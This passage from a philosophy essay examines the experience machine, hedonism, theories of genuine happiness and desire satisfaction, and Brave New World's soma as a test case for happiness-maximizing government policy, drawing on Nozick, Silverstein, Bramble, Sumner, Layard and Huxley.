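2. People who understood the offer, and thought only about their own good, would choose the life that was best for them.
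3. Most people who understood the offer, and thought only about their own good, would refuse it.

Therefore, how life feels from the inside is not the only thing that is good for people.

The conclusion rules out hedonism and every other theory on which only mental states make a life go well. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, calls such theories "experientialism". She accepts something close to premise (1): a real life could in principle contain as much pleasure as a machine life, but it is very unlikely to, and the machine is far more dependable.

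Premise (2) is too strong, since people often misjudge what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore prefers a weaker argument that treats refusals as evidence. Most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is good for them. A hedonist can answer this argument with a better explanation. One candidate is that people prefer to keep the life they already have, which experimenters have tested by reversing the choice.

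Nozick argued in 1989 that people want contact with reality because it is valuable, rather than the other way around. He therefore doesn't have to say that a good life consists in getting what one wants. But on his view the desire for reality is only evidence of what is good, and that evidence could be misleading.

### Refusing for other people's sake

A woman might refuse the machine because she has children to look after. Nozick tries to remove this motive by letting everybody else plug in, but people don't stop worrying just because they are told to. The Encyclopedia reports that some still explain their refusal by citing responsibilities to others, or by saying they can't ignore a husband and son. It adds that even someone who thought only total happiness mattered should stay out if she could persuade two other people to go in, because two blissful lives are better than one.

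Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, thinks Nozick succeeds in setting duties aside. He is more troubled by values that nobody can remove from the example. A life in a tank may seem ugly or unworthy of a human being and still go very well for the person living it. The philosopher James Griffin says he would prefer reality because it would make his own life better, not because it would be nobler. Silverstein replies that Griffin gives no argument for this, and that people may be unable to tell these judgements apart.

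Hawkins says she would refuse because she would never again know what was happening to the people she loves, and being assured that they would be all right would comfort her little. She tends to think that such knowledge is good for her, but is fairly sure she would want it even if it weren't. This makes premise (3) very hard to establish. To use refusals against hedonism, one has to separate self-interested motives from other motives, which requires already having a theory of what is good for people.

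This reply is a strong defense of hedonism about wellbeing, but it doesn't help happiness maximization much. Suppose hedonism is true and everyone refuses the machine out of duty, curiosity or a sense of dignity. Then people put some aims ahead of their own wellbeing, and an authority that counts only wellbeing gives those aims no weight. Defenders of happiness maximization still have to explain why those aims should count for nothing.

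### Whether happiness produced the desire for reality

Silverstein also points out that the word "matters" is ambiguous. Something can matter to people because they care about it or because it is good for them, and Nozick moves from the first meaning to the second. To show that people can care about something that isn't good for them, Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that gives nearly everyone an overwhelming desire to smoke. These smokers get no pleasure from smoking, neglect the rest of their lives, and turn down a cure because they want nothing except the next cigarette. Nearly everyone wants to smoke for its own sake, but smoking does them no good.

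He then offers an explanation of why people desire reality, drawing on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. A desire grows stronger when acting on it makes people happy and fades when acting on it makes them unhappy. Eventually people want the thing for its own sake. A student who takes up philosophy because she enjoys it may carry on for a while after the enjoyment has gone. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick noticed that people who aim only at their own pleasure tend to get less of it. The desire for happiness alone therefore keeps fading, while desires for friendship and independence keep growing. People also repeatedly find that deception ends in suffering, so they come to want the truth. Deception in the machine would never hurt them, but by then their aversion to it is fixed. Silverstein concludes that their lives would go better for them in the machine, but that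 it is still good that they don't want to plug in.

Huxley's Deltas show how he could be right, since nobody would treat their conditioned horror of roses as evidence that roses are bad. Still, what causes a desire can differ from what justifies it. A boy who first practises the piano for sweets from his mother may come to love music, and the way he started doesn't show that sweets are what makes music worth playing.

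Silverstein also makes the bolder claim that all desires trace back to happiness, and that the best explanation of this is that only happiness is good for people. But happiness can be traced back further, since people presumably enjoy food and company because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and have children. By the same reasoning, survival and children would be the only real goods, and happiness would be just one more thing that people have come to want.

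The Encyclopedia objects that Silverstein has to assume people are motivated only by pleasure. This is a little unfair, since he says plainly that people come to want other things for their own sake. His more modest point survives both objections. People formed their feelings about illusion in a world where illusion usually hurts, so those feelings may be a poor guide to a world where it doesn't. This makes refusals weaker evidence against hedonism, though not evidence for it.

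### Bramble on the pleasures of love

In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) says he thinks many people would still judge machine life to be worse for them after putting aside their fears and prejudices, and he looks for a hedonist reason why they might be right. He suggests that the machine might not be able to provide all the pleasures of love and friendship, which he thinks are among the greatest there are. If so, premise (1) is false.

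Bramble says that people who don't really love someone get small things wrong, such as being too patient or not patient enough, or missing chances to comfort or amuse. The person they deceive gets less pleasure, even if he never works out what is missing. Bramble's example is Truman, the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, who has lived since birth among actors on a television set without knowing it. Bramble says Truman is miserable because nobody around him loves him.

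The philosopher Stephen Law uses the same film to argue against hedonism in an essay for the John Templeton Foundation, *The Experience Machine Beckons. How Should We Respond?* (2026). Law describes Truman's life as idyllic until he starts to notice clues. He imagines a twin whose life feels exactly the same but whose wife really loves him, and says the twin's life is surely far better. Bramble and Law can't both be right about how Truman feels, and much of their disagreement about hedonism depends on how he feels. Law also expects AI companions to become more engaging, more affirming and less demanding than any human friend. That would count against Bramble, though he could answer that an engaging companion may still not provide the full range of love's pleasures over many years.

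The Encyclopedia makes the simpler complaint that Bramble breaks the rules of the example, because Nozick says the machine can give the experience of being loved. Bramble replies that if the machine really could do this, plugging in would be best, and contrary intuitions would count for very little because nobody can picture how the machine would do it. He offers a version that is easier to picture, a "Same-Experiences Machine" that works out exactly how a person's life would have gone if she had stayed outside and gives her those experiences. Bramble thinks that using it would make no difference to her wellbeing.

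He admits that not everyone will agree. A mother on this machine would have the experience of watching her daughter grow up, while the real girl grew up without her. That is obviously bad for the girl, and many people will think the mother has lost something too.

Bramble's positive argument for hedonism is that nothing can benefit people unless it affects their experiences. If fame or success could benefit people without affecting their experiences, he says, it could also benefit them after they died. But Vincent van Gogh's enormous posthumous fame did not make his life any less unfortunate. A critic who thinks that knowing the truth about one's life is good in itself can accept the point about van Gogh and still reject Bramble's conclusion. Knowledge needs a living person to have it, so the critic can agree that death ends all benefits.

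Bramble holds that a pleasure which merely repeats an earlier one adds nothing in itself to how well a person's life has gone, although it may relax her or keep her going. A nightly dose of soma that always feels the same would soon be almost worthless by this standard. Bramble can therefore object to a lifetime of soma without appealing to truth or freedom. But a defender of happiness maximization can't simply adopt his theory, because an official could then no longer find the best policy by adding up everyone's happiness.

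### Two lives that feel the same

Hawkins thinks most of the confusion comes from asking readers to choose whether to enter an experience machine. She replaces the choice with a comparison, adapted from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which nobody has to leave a family or trust an untested machine. Molly has a wonderful life and dies at 100. Her identical twin, Polly, is put into an experience machine a few minutes after birth, has exactly the same experiences as Molly, and also dies content at 100. A hedonist has to say that the two lives were equally good for the women who lived them. Anyone who thinks Molly's was better should reject hedonism.

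The comparison removes many of the distracting motives, though probably not all of them. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that in cases like this one, people prefer the real life because it does some good in the world, which is a moral judgement. Bramble finds it hard to form a clear view of such cases because he is tempted to say that a single stream of experience means a single person. Molly's life is also just as happy as Polly's, so preferring it means giving up no happiness. Even someone who thinks hedonism is very probably true therefore has a reason to prefer it, in case contact with reality counts for something. The example may show that reality has some value, but it can't show how much.

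Hawkins also warns critics of hedonism against trying to prove too much. Her students often say that a homeless orphan in a slum might be right to plug in. She thinks a critic can agree, because the critic only has to deny that life in the machine is the *best* life. For the same reason, Layard and De Neve's example of the prisoner in the rat-infested cell doesn't refute the critic.

If Polly's life is worse, it could be for at least two reasons. She wanted to visit Japan and never went, and she does not know that she never went. Either problem can occur without the other. A scientist who dies before learning that her last experiment worked got what she wanted without knowing it. Another may learn that her experiment failed, so she knows the truth even though she did not get what she wanted.

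Neither explanation gives a reason to object to the life of Huxley's Epsilon lift operator, who has the job he wants and knows he has it. An objection to his life would have to rest on something like Nozick's idea that it matters what sort of person one is. The comparison of Molly and Polly doesn't support that idea, because the example doesn't make them differ in character.

### A pill for the joy of discovery

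Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, discusses a pill of this kind in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be so much fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them, and each man was surprised by the other's attitude.

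This case avoids some of the problems with the tank case. The scientist who takes the pill stays in the world, keeps her family and may know exactly what the pill does. She gives up only the discovery. The case is still morally complicated if the discovery would have cured a disease, but we can suppose that it was a theorem with no practical use. If she still has a reason to prefer finding the theorem to feeling as if she had found it, discovery has some value apart from the joy it brings.

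Yudkowsky's main point is that a defender of happiness would have to prove that happiness is the only consequence people value for its own sake, which he calls a tough standard to meet. Showing that happiness plays a part in every decision, or even that it is the most important consequence of every decision, would not be enough. He also thinks that full value requires both a real discovery and somebody who enjoys it. A screensaver making beautiful pictures that nobody ever saw would have no value to him.

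He applies the same thinking to freedom. He cares whether people reach a happy future by their own efforts or because a "puppet master" arranged it for them, even if they could never tell the difference. He would count the manipulation as a loss in itself. These are Yudkowsky's own values, and Silverstein would ask where he acquired them. But Stock's claim that nobody would bother with research is a prediction about behaviour, and Yudkowsky's refusal is at least one exception to it.

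### From private choices to public policy

Critics of Layard applied this argument to governments. In *Happiness*, Layard had reasoned that goals such as health, freedom and accomplishment often conflict, so people look for one ultimate goal by which to judge the others. He thought this goal was happiness because, unlike the others, it is self-evidently good. Don Arthur's Club Troppo blog post *Richard Layard's blue pill utopia* quotes a scornful 2005 reply from Will Wilkinson, later a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute. Wilkinson says he would give up some happiness to keep his autonomy or to accomplish something of great value. He thinks those things are also self-evidently good, if anything is. He adds that people also want happiness for the sake of other things, since happy people are kinder and get more done.

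Wilkinson's position is easier to defend than that of John the Savage, who claims the right to typhoid and lice along with poetry. Wilkinson need only be willing to trade some happiness for something else he values. If people knowingly make such trades, a government that maximizes happiness will reverse their choices whenever doing so would make them happier.

In an appraisal, those choices would look like mistakes. Suppose a machine would raise a woman's rating of her life from 6 to 9 for forty years, and she refuses it. She gives up 120 WELLBYs, worth £1.56 million at £13,000 each (without discounting). If she refuses because she wants a real life, she values that more than the three extra points a year. Part of her refusal may be mere attachment to what is familiar, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how much she values reality. But the appraisal counts only the loss and gives reality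 no value, which is hard to defend.

Layard and De Neve's assurance that freedom matters to wellbeing doesn't help in this case, because the machine would make her forget that she refused. Arthur makes a similar point with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods and feed them a simulated world. One character, Cypher, asks to return to the simulation and remember nothing. Arthur says that Layard would have to side with the machines. The film is a poor test, since the machines have enslaved the people in the pods and viewers may be reacting to the enslavement. Layard's own proposals were much milder, and Wilkinson's *In Pursuit of Happiness Research* (2007) lists among them higher income taxes, strict controls on advertising and paid parental leave. Arthur objects to the principle behind the proposals, under which the pods would be the right choice if they made people happiest.

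Layard does have a point about conflicting goals. In a comment on Arthur's post, Nicholas Gruen said that a government has to divide its budget between causes as different as sports training and help for blind people, and needs a common way to compare them. The psychologist Barry Schwartz made a similar argument in reply to Wilkinson in Cato Unbound's *Reasoned Evaluation or Blind Faith* (2007). He agreed that the science of happiness should not determine policy, but said Wilkinson had ignored that states do make policy.

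Wilkinson had set out his alternative two days earlier, in Cato Unbound's *The Quest for a Scientific Politics of Happiness* (2007). Reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good, so he wants governments to maintain general rules under which people with different aims can cooperate. He would welcome it if this made them happy, but nobody has to define or measure happiness. This is attractive as a description of a constitution, but it gives less help to the official dividing £20 billion between a happiness drug and a programme of talking therapy, who has to weigh happiness against whatever else people care about.

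Once she does that, she may still choose the drug. A person who would give up one point of happiness to stay in touch with reality might not give up five, and Nozick granted that a large enough gain in happiness could change his verdict on a declining life. A government that valued truth, freedom and achievement as well as happiness would have good reason to stop its citizens from spending their whole lives in the tank, but much less reason to forbid an occasional gramme of soma.

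## The view that only genuine happiness should count

A defender of happiness can respond to the experience machine by saying that only genuine happiness makes a life go well, without listing truth and freedom as separate goods. Happiness is *genuine* if it meets some further condition, such as being informed, autonomous or fitting to the person's real life. The two positions have different implications for unhappy people. A miserable scientist who makes a great discovery has gained something if knowledge is a separate good, but nothing if knowledge matters only as a condition on happiness, because she has no happiness for it to improve.

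This reply keeps the aim of maximizing happiness but denies that soma would produce much of it. Whether the reply works depends on the condition happiness must meet to count as genuine, and philosophers have proposed several.

### What could make happiness genuine

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He held that one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both well and can enjoy them prefer it even when it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other. Mill thought such people plainly prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, and that few of them would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have.

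Soma would presumably rank low on this test, but one judge in the novel, Linda, prefers it. She grew up in the World State, spent years on the reservation, and on her return chooses soma until it kills her. Mill's answer to such cases was that the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily in people who get no chance to use it, so those who choose the lower pleasure have often lost the ability to enjoy the higher one. This may be true of Linda, but it makes the test's result very hard to challenge, since a preference for soma becomes a reason to disqualify the judge. Mill's view better explains the objection to conditioning, because the state starves Epsilon embryos of oxygen and so rules out the higher pleasures for them before birth. It does not explain the objection to the experience machine well, because writing a great novel is a higher pleasure and the user gets that pleasure in full.

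Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, holds that welfare is authentic happiness. A person is authentically happy if she is satisfied with her life and her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Her satisfaction is informed if learning the truth about her life would not change her judgment of it. A woman's contentment with a husband who deceives her is not informed if she would think worse of her life on finding out. A person's satisfaction is autonomous if the standards by which she judges her life are her own, rather than the result of indoctrination or something similar.

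An adult who takes a nightly tablet, knowing what it does, can meet both conditions. A Beta who has been through thirty months of sleep-teaching apparently fails the second. The machine's users differ in how they would respond to the truth. Most people would be appalled to learn that they had never written the novel, but Cypher in *The Matrix* already knows the truth and doesn't mind it. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that these conditions commit Sumner to an extreme form of subjectivism. Cypher's case illustrates the difficulty, because if deception harms only people who would object to it, it does no harm to someone who doesn't care about the truth, even if it lasts his whole life.

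Fred Feldman, in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), keeps hedonism but adjusts it. He treats pleasure as an attitude towards something, as when a man enjoys the fact that his daughter is home. In one version of the theory, a pleasure is worth more if its object is true; in another, if its object deserves to be enjoyed.

The truth adjustment reduces the value of the machine user's pleasure in her imaginary novel. It does little to reduce the value of soma pleasure, because someone who takes a gramme and enjoys the fact that she feels splendid is enjoying something true. It doesn't reduce the value of the Epsilon lift operator's pleasure at all. Huxley describes him in raptures when the lift reaches the roof and the sunlight comes in, and the sunlight is real. The desert adjustment might reduce the value of both pleasures, but sunlight seems a good thing to enjoy. An official who applied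 this adjustment would also need a list of what deserves enjoyment, and the World State could write that list to suit itself.

*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, compares soma to cocaine without the side effects or the addiction, and objects that it severs feeling from living. In an ordinary good life, people feel happy because of what they are doing and whom they are with, whereas a soma user feels happy regardless. The objection also applies to the experience machine, whose user does almost nothing. It has less force against the conditioned worker, because his satisfaction does come from his job. It is also weaker against Pearce's proposal to raise people's baseline mood, since their moods would still rise and fall with events.

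The philosopher Jan-Willem van der Rijt applies a similar idea to government and claims that happiness has value for policy only under certain conditions. Kant took a similar view of happiness in general, holding that it is not always good because a wicked person's uninterrupted prosperity gives an impartial observer no satisfaction.

| Test | Soma | Conditioning | Experience machine |
|---|---|---|---|
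| Mill: do people who know both prefer it? | Probably fails | Fails if it stunts the mind | Passes |
| Sumner: is it informed and autonomous? | Passes if the user understands and chooses it | Fails on autonomy | Depends on whether the truth would upset the user |
| Feldman: is the object of the pleasure true? | Passes | Passes | Mostly fails |
| Feldman: does the object deserve it? | Unclear | Depends on the work | Unclear |
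| President's Council: does the feeling come from living? | Fails | Largely passes | Fails |

None of these tests clearly excludes all three techniques. A critic who wants to reject all three has to combine tests or find an objection that does not concern the quality of the happiness.

### Putting a weight on induced happiness

Suppose an official accepts that induced happiness, the kind that comes from a drug, conditioning or a device and not from anything good in a person's life, is worth less than the ordinary kind. To use this in an appraisal, she needs to know how much less. Let *w* be the weight she gives to a point of induced happiness, where a genuine point has a weight of 1. A life at an induced 9 then ties with a life at a genuine 6 when

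9*w* = 6, so *w* = 2/3

At any higher weight, she must prefer the induced 9. At a weight below 0.6, even an induced 10 counts for less than a genuine 6, so a low weight seems to solve the problem.

It solves it for a single life on a scale that stops at 10, but governments deal with many people. Take the earlier budget example, in which a drug produced a WELLBY for £500 and a social programme produced one for £3,000. If induced points count at a quarter, the drug costs £2,000 per weighted WELLBY, and the official still buys it. If they count at a tenth, it costs £5,000 and she chooses the social programme. Then the drug's patent expires and its price falls to £50 a year. The weighted cost drops to £500, and the drug wins again. In general it wins whenever

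*w* > cost of a WELLBY from the drug ÷ cost of a WELLBY from the programme

so for any fixed weight above zero, there is a price at which the government should spend the money on induced happiness.

A weight of zero avoids this but disadvantages people who need medicine. Suppose a severely depressed woman rates her life at 3, and an antidepressant raises her to 6. If the official gives no weight to induced gains, the treatment counts as worthless. If the official instead applies the weight to everything the woman feels while on the drug, she goes from a genuine 3 to 6*w*. The treatment then counts as a harm at any weight below a half, and at zero it counts as being as bad as her death.

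A more promising rule gives induced happiness full weight up to some threshold, perhaps 5, and none above it. It would count two of the three points the depressed woman gains from treatment, and nothing that soma adds for people who are already content. But suppose tenants are miserable because their houses are damp, and either soma or repairs would raise them from 3 to 5. The rule counts both gains equally, so it would favor soma if soma is cheaper, as it probably is.

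The tenants and the depressed woman seem to differ in whether their moods fit their lives. The tenants have something to be miserable about. The woman may have a kind family and work she used to enjoy, in which case the depression distorts her view of her life and the drug corrects it. A drug can then produce genuine happiness, so the official should ask whether the happiness fits the person's life rather than what caused it. This seems to me to describe the two cases correctly, but the official would have to decide how happy each person's circumstances entitle them to be. Surveys of life satisfaction were attractive largely because they let officials avoid that decision.

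### Leaving the judgement to citizens

In *A happy choice*, Frijters, Clark and colleagues, including Layard (2020), argue that a government pursuing wellbeing has to acknowledge its citizens as political agents, and should therefore rely on their own evaluations of their lives. This gives some protection against soma, because the pleasure it brings counts only if it raises a person's rating of her life. It gives less protection against the experience machine, whose user would rate her life very highly but be wrong about most of it.

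The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius propose that officials promote what people themselves see as good for them. Officials need not first decide which theory of wellbeing is true. Pleasure counts for a hedonist, and achievement for her neighbour, because that is what each of them values.

This proposal handles the machine better. The earlier appraisal recorded a woman's refusal of the machine as a loss of 120 WELLBYs. If she values a real life more than the extra points, an official following Haybron and Tiberius would not count plugging in as an improvement for her. In principle, the proposal also avoids the weighting problem, since each person supplies her own weights. A woman with depression who wants to feel better can give full weight to the effects of her antidepressant.

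The rule works less well when a policy changes what people value. In present-day Britain, officials who followed it could hardly introduce sleep-teaching, because most parents want their children to think for themselves. But a World Controller who followed it could hardly abolish sleep-teaching, because his citizens value stability, new clothes and soma. The rule protects whatever values people already have. Embryos on the conveyor have none, so the rule can't settle which values the state should cultivate in them.

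### Lenina's verdict on her own life

One night Bernard stops his helicopter over the English Channel so he and Lenina can look at the sea. The dark water and the silence horrify her. He says they make him feel more like himself and less like a cell in the social body, and asks if she doesn't want to be free. She answers that she *is* free, free to have the most wonderful time, and that everybody is happy nowadays.

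Lenina passes a test that requires only that people endorse their lives. She also seems to pass one that requires them to be well informed. She works in the hatchery, where she injects embryos against tropical diseases, and she remembers waking one night as a child and hearing the whispering under her pillow. Her colleague Henry Foster tells her that if she were an Epsilon, her conditioning would have made her just as thankful not to be a Beta or an Alpha. She knows roughly how the state made her what she is, and this doesn't bother her.

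The view therefore depends on an account of autonomy. The simplest account, on which Lenina's values are not her own because the state put them there, would also apply to the values that parents give every child. A better account depends on whether she can now step back from her values and ask whether they are any good, as a person with an ordinary upbringing usually can. Lenina seems unable to do this. She can't make sense of Bernard's question, and she can't imagine why he would refuse soma when he has such dreadful ideas. Soma helps her avoid reflection, but on this account it is more a symptom than a cause, because her conditioning had already left her with little capacity to reflect.

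A four-year-old can't step back from her values either, and nor can some adults with severe intellectual disabilities. Being happy is still good for these people, and a government has reason to care whether they are happy. Neither would be true if only autonomous happiness contributed to wellbeing. Lenina, too, is surely better off content than she would be with toothache.

A defender of autonomy could say that autonomy matters only for people who would have developed the capacity for it if nobody had interfered. This distinguishes Lenina from the four-year-old and identifies something bad that the World State has done to her. But the bad thing is the loss of an ability, which would be bad whether or not she was happy. The defender now seems to be treating autonomy as a good in its own right, which the appeal to genuine happiness was meant to avoid.

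### The desire machine

Perhaps it was a mistake to start from happiness. On a *desire theory* of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. This easily explains what is wrong with the experience machine, since the user wants to write a novel and doesn't write one.

Desires can be made to match the world by changing the world or by changing the desires. In *The Desire Machine*, neuroscientists operate on a person so that she wants everything that actually happens. She returns to real life with no frustrated desires and no false beliefs about it, but she also loses any motive to change anything and slides into lethargy. A desire theory implies that the operation was very good for her.

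Neither the earlier desires nor the later ones are a good standard for judging a change of desire. A five-year-old who wants to be an astronaut is less likely to become one if she stops wanting it, so by her desires at the time she should never stop. By that standard, growing up would be a series of mistakes. Judging by the later desires allows her to grow up, but it favours whichever desires are easiest to satisfy. It would then be better to want to do woodwork than to want to go to Mars, and best of all to have the machine make one want what one already has.

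A defender of the desire theory might seek a middle way by requiring new desires to grow coherently out of old ones. A person shouldn't want both a thing and its opposite, and should want the means to her ends. Ordinary changes of mind can meet these standards one step at a time, while the machine replaces a person's desires all at once. *The Desire Machine* contains several objections. An adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of what she wanted at five. A person with no desires is perfectly coherent, and so was Stalin when he wanted to send his enemies to Siberia. Most seriously, a rule about how to change one's desires can at best explain why a person shouldn't enter the machine. It doesn't explain why she would be worse off inside, and if she would be better off, it is odd to tell her to stay out for her own good.

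The remedy proposed there weights each satisfied desire by how *fitting* it is, meaning how much its object is worth wanting. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and belief is fitting when it is true, so desire could have a standard too. After the operation, the patient wants every injustice in the world to happen just as it does. By this measure, satisfying that desire does her little good, because injustice isn't worth wanting.

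Weighting desires by their fittingness is probably the right direction, but adding up the weighted desires brings back the earlier problem with totals. Suppose a woman has ten satisfied desires, each with a fittingness of 0.8, for a total of 8. If the desires she would have in the machine have an average fittingness of only 0.1, eighty-one of them would give her a higher total, and a person who wants everything that happens has far more than eighty-one. To imply that she is better off outside the machine, the theory has to give many of these desires a weight of zero or less, or take an average instead of a sum.

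The Epsilon is an even harder case, because what is fitting to want can vary from one creature to another. For example, it makes sense for a dog, but not its owner, to want dog food. The World State designed the Epsilon to operate a lift. If fittingness depends on what he is like now, his wish to spend his life in the lift may be entirely fitting. If it depends on what he could have been, judging his wish means comparing him with a person who never existed.

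Dan Lowe and Joseph Stenberg raise a related problem in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017), arguing that if Nozick's machine seriously threatens hedonism, it threatens desire theories just as seriously. A desire theory gives the expected answer about most people, but only because they happen to want contact with reality. The theory would imply that someone who wanted only pleasant experiences should enter the tank. Anyone who thinks life in the tank is poor will probably think so in his case too, and may even feel sorrier for him.

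### Artificial moods and inauthentic ones

The Council also worried that patients who take mood drugs may wonder whether their happiness is "fully their own". Walker replies that this worry confuses two distinctions. A trait is *artificial* if it comes from an intervention such as surgery or a pill, and *natural* if the body produces it unaided. It is *authentic* if it reflects the person's values and decisions, and *inauthentic* if it doesn't.

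Walker's example is Chris, who has surgery and takes hormones to change from a male to a female appearance. Her new appearance is artificial but more authentic than the old one, because it expresses the person she has always felt herself to be. Suzie, the reverse case, was born cheerful, but she admires Edvard Munch and thinks that more misery would make her a better artist. Her good mood is natural but inauthentic, and a pill that made her gloomier would make her more authentic. Walker concedes that his happiness pill would not suit everyone, and that a person given it without her knowledge would have a happiness that was both artificial and inauthentic. But he denies that taking such a pill is always a kind of falsehood. He also thinks the Council should explain why happiness can be genuine in a depressed patient on medication but not in a healthy person on the same medication.

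On these definitions he is clearly right. But if authenticity means agreement with one's own values, Lenina's happiness on soma once again counts as authentic, because she approves of taking the drug. Bernard's would not, since he tells her when she offers him soma to cheer him up that he would rather be himself, "Myself and nasty". In a footnote, Walker mentions that the bioethicist Carl Elliott has asked whether the wish to be cheerful is itself inauthentic, a surrender to the spirit of the age. That worry is more serious than the one about pills, and distinguishing the artificial from the authentic doesn't remove it.

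A drug might also change the values by which its user judges it. A quiet, melancholy man might take the pill and report a month later that he finally feels like himself, while his earlier self might have called him a stranger. This is the desire machine's problem on a small scale. He can at least stop taking the drug and decide whether he wants to go back, whereas someone whose conditioning began in the bottle has no earlier self to return to.

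The Council also complained that happiness drugs would make people's feelings inappropriate, writing that "an untroubled soul in a troubling world is a shrunken human being". Walker answers with evidence about people who are naturally very happy. The happiest 14% of respondents in the World Values Survey had still felt bad at some point in the previous few weeks, and the psychologists Ed Diener and Martin Seligman found that the happiest college students had the full range of moods. Nobody would call Friedman's cheerful widow shrunken, since she grieved too.

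He is persuasive about grief, but remorse may be different. A man who has badly hurt a friend and feels only a brief twinge still has the full range of emotions, but he may never apologize. Evidence that happy people sometimes feel bad doesn't show that they feel bad enough when the situation calls for it.

### The moksha-medicine

Huxley returned to the subject in *Island* (1962), thirty years after *Brave New World*. The novel is set on Pala, a fictional island where a Buddhist king and a Scottish doctor have founded a good society. Like the citizens of *Brave New World*, its people take a drug. They call it the moksha-medicine, after a Sanskrit word for liberation, or the "reality revealer". They meditate every day but take the drug only a few times a year.

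Soma helps people forget themselves, while the moksha-medicine is supposed to show them what they are. One islander, Vijaya, says that people who know themselves well are no longer driven by their unconscious to do ugly and absurd things. Mrs Rao, who claims no talent or cleverness, says she has become more sensitive and more skilful at understanding and helping people. If such reports are true, the drug passes the Council's test, because it improves users' lives with other people and most of the benefit comes when they are sober.

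Murugan, the island's young crown prince, objects that the drug's visions aren't real. Dr Robert MacPhail, a grandson of the founding doctor, compares them with music, which doesn't refer to anything outside itself. Perhaps it all happens inside the skull, he says, but it can still open people's eyes and transform their lives. This answers the charge of escapism well, but it concedes a lot, because a drug that reveals reality should produce true beliefs, and Dr Robert ends by saying that it hardly matters whether they are true.

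His defence works better if becoming oneself is something a person does rather than discovers, since there may be no finished self for the drug to uncover. Before a group of adolescents take their first dose, Dr Robert tells them that the experience will pass, and asks whether they will treat it as an evening at the puppet show or change their lives because of it. If a woman decides months later, with a clear head, to live by what she felt that night, she has made the result her own, which Lenina never does with soma.

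But he has also told the adolescents what they are about to find out. The Palanese condition their children too, though more kindly than the World State does, and teach them what the visions mean before they have any. It would be reassuring if someone in the novel took the moksha-medicine and concluded that Pala was wrong about the good life, but no one does. Murugan, the island's chief dissenter, refuses to try the drug and eventually betrays Pala to the dictator of the neighboring country.

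## The view that the wrong lies in the authority's power

The dictator who takes over Pala could presumably seize its supply of moksha-medicine too. If he gave it to his oil workers every evening to keep them quiet, most readers would object, even though it would be the same drug that Mrs Rao takes. Perhaps the wrong in soma likewise lies in who hands it out and why, and even a hedonist can hold this view.

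### The problem of happiness

Huxley came close to this view in the foreword he added to the novel in 1946. He argues that government by clubs and firing squads is inefficient, and that a really efficient totalitarian state would rule over slaves who need no coercion "because they love their servitude". He expects the Manhattan Projects of the future to be huge government inquiries into how to produce that love, which politicians and scientists will call "the problem of happiness". Rulers would first have to provide economic security. They would then need better techniques of suggestion, a science for matching people to jobs, a harmless and more enjoyable substitute for alcohol and, eventually, eugenics. A kind government might also want several of these things, since security, suitable work and a safer substitute for alcohol would improve most people's lives. Huxley's complaint is therefore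 largely about the rulers' purpose in providing them.

The foreword also contains an objection unrelated to rulers. In the sane society that Huxley wishes he had put in the book, the greatest happiness principle would come second to humanity's "Final End", a mystical knowledge of God. Anyone who accepts that has a reason to distrust soma whoever supplies it. But Huxley (1958), in *Brave New World Revisited, An Essay*, calls soma "not intrinsically evil" and thinks a harmless drug of that kind might be a major blessing, since people will always take something and the alternatives include alcohol and opium. He objects there to rulers who use the drug to make their subjects help preserve the social hierarchy, and he calls the novel's rulers tyrants even though they were benevolent.

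His book *Brave New World Revisited* (1958) explains how such rulers would use drugs. The daily ration of soma protected the state against unrest and subversive ideas, and made people more susceptible to propaganda. A dictator would probably not have to force anyone to take such pills, only make them available. American doctors were already writing 48 million prescriptions a year for tranquillizers. Pharmacists would push stimulants during a national crisis and tranquillizers between crises. Huxley also recalls a biochemist who joked at a symposium that the United States should give the Soviet people fifty billion doses of a tranquillizer. The joke depends on the idea that a gift could make people feel better while weakening them against a rival.

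The novel shows this kind of power on a small scale. After Linda dies, John walks into a crowd of 162 Deltas waiting for their soma after work at the hospital. They jostle, and the official in charge slams the lid of his cash-box and says, "I shall stop the distribution unless I have good behaviour." They go still. When John throws the tablets out of the window, they attack him, and the police spray soma vapour over the crowd and play a recorded voice begging everyone to be happy and good. Two minutes later the Deltas are hugging one another. John is willing to coerce them too. When they don't respond to his offer of freedom, he says he will make them free whether they want to be or not.

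The official who threatens to withhold soma from the Deltas could have threatened to withhold bread instead. Governments that supply pensions or insulin hold a similar power, and few people conclude that they should stop supplying them. A pensioner has a legal right to her pension and a court that will enforce it, while the Deltas have neither. So the scene is a good argument against letting officials hand out soma at their discretion, but a weaker one against supplying it at all.

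### One drug under four policies

The safe tablet discussed earlier raises a person's rating of her life by one point. A government could permit it, subsidize it, make it the default or impose it, and the arguments against it begin to apply at different stages.

If the government merely *permits* the tablet, adults who know what it does buy it from competing firms. They consent, and no official can threaten to withhold it. The worry about losing justified discontent still applies, because a woman with a bullying manager might take the tablet, feel better and stay in the job. Huxley worried in 1958 that tranquillizers were stopping some people from giving enough trouble, even to themselves. But nobody has planned the woman's acquiescence, and she can stop taking the tablet and see how the job looks without it.

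Dependence on the supplier begins when the government subsidizes the tablet. Officials can then attach conditions, for instance by giving it free only to unemployed people who attend interviews. If the tablet also costs less than enforcing the law against bullying managers, a minister who wants a contented workforce has a reason to prefer the tablet. The woman still consents, but the offer she accepts may have replaced a better one. An unconditional legal right to the tablet would prevent officials from threatening to withhold it, but the minister would still have a reason to prefer it to enforcement.

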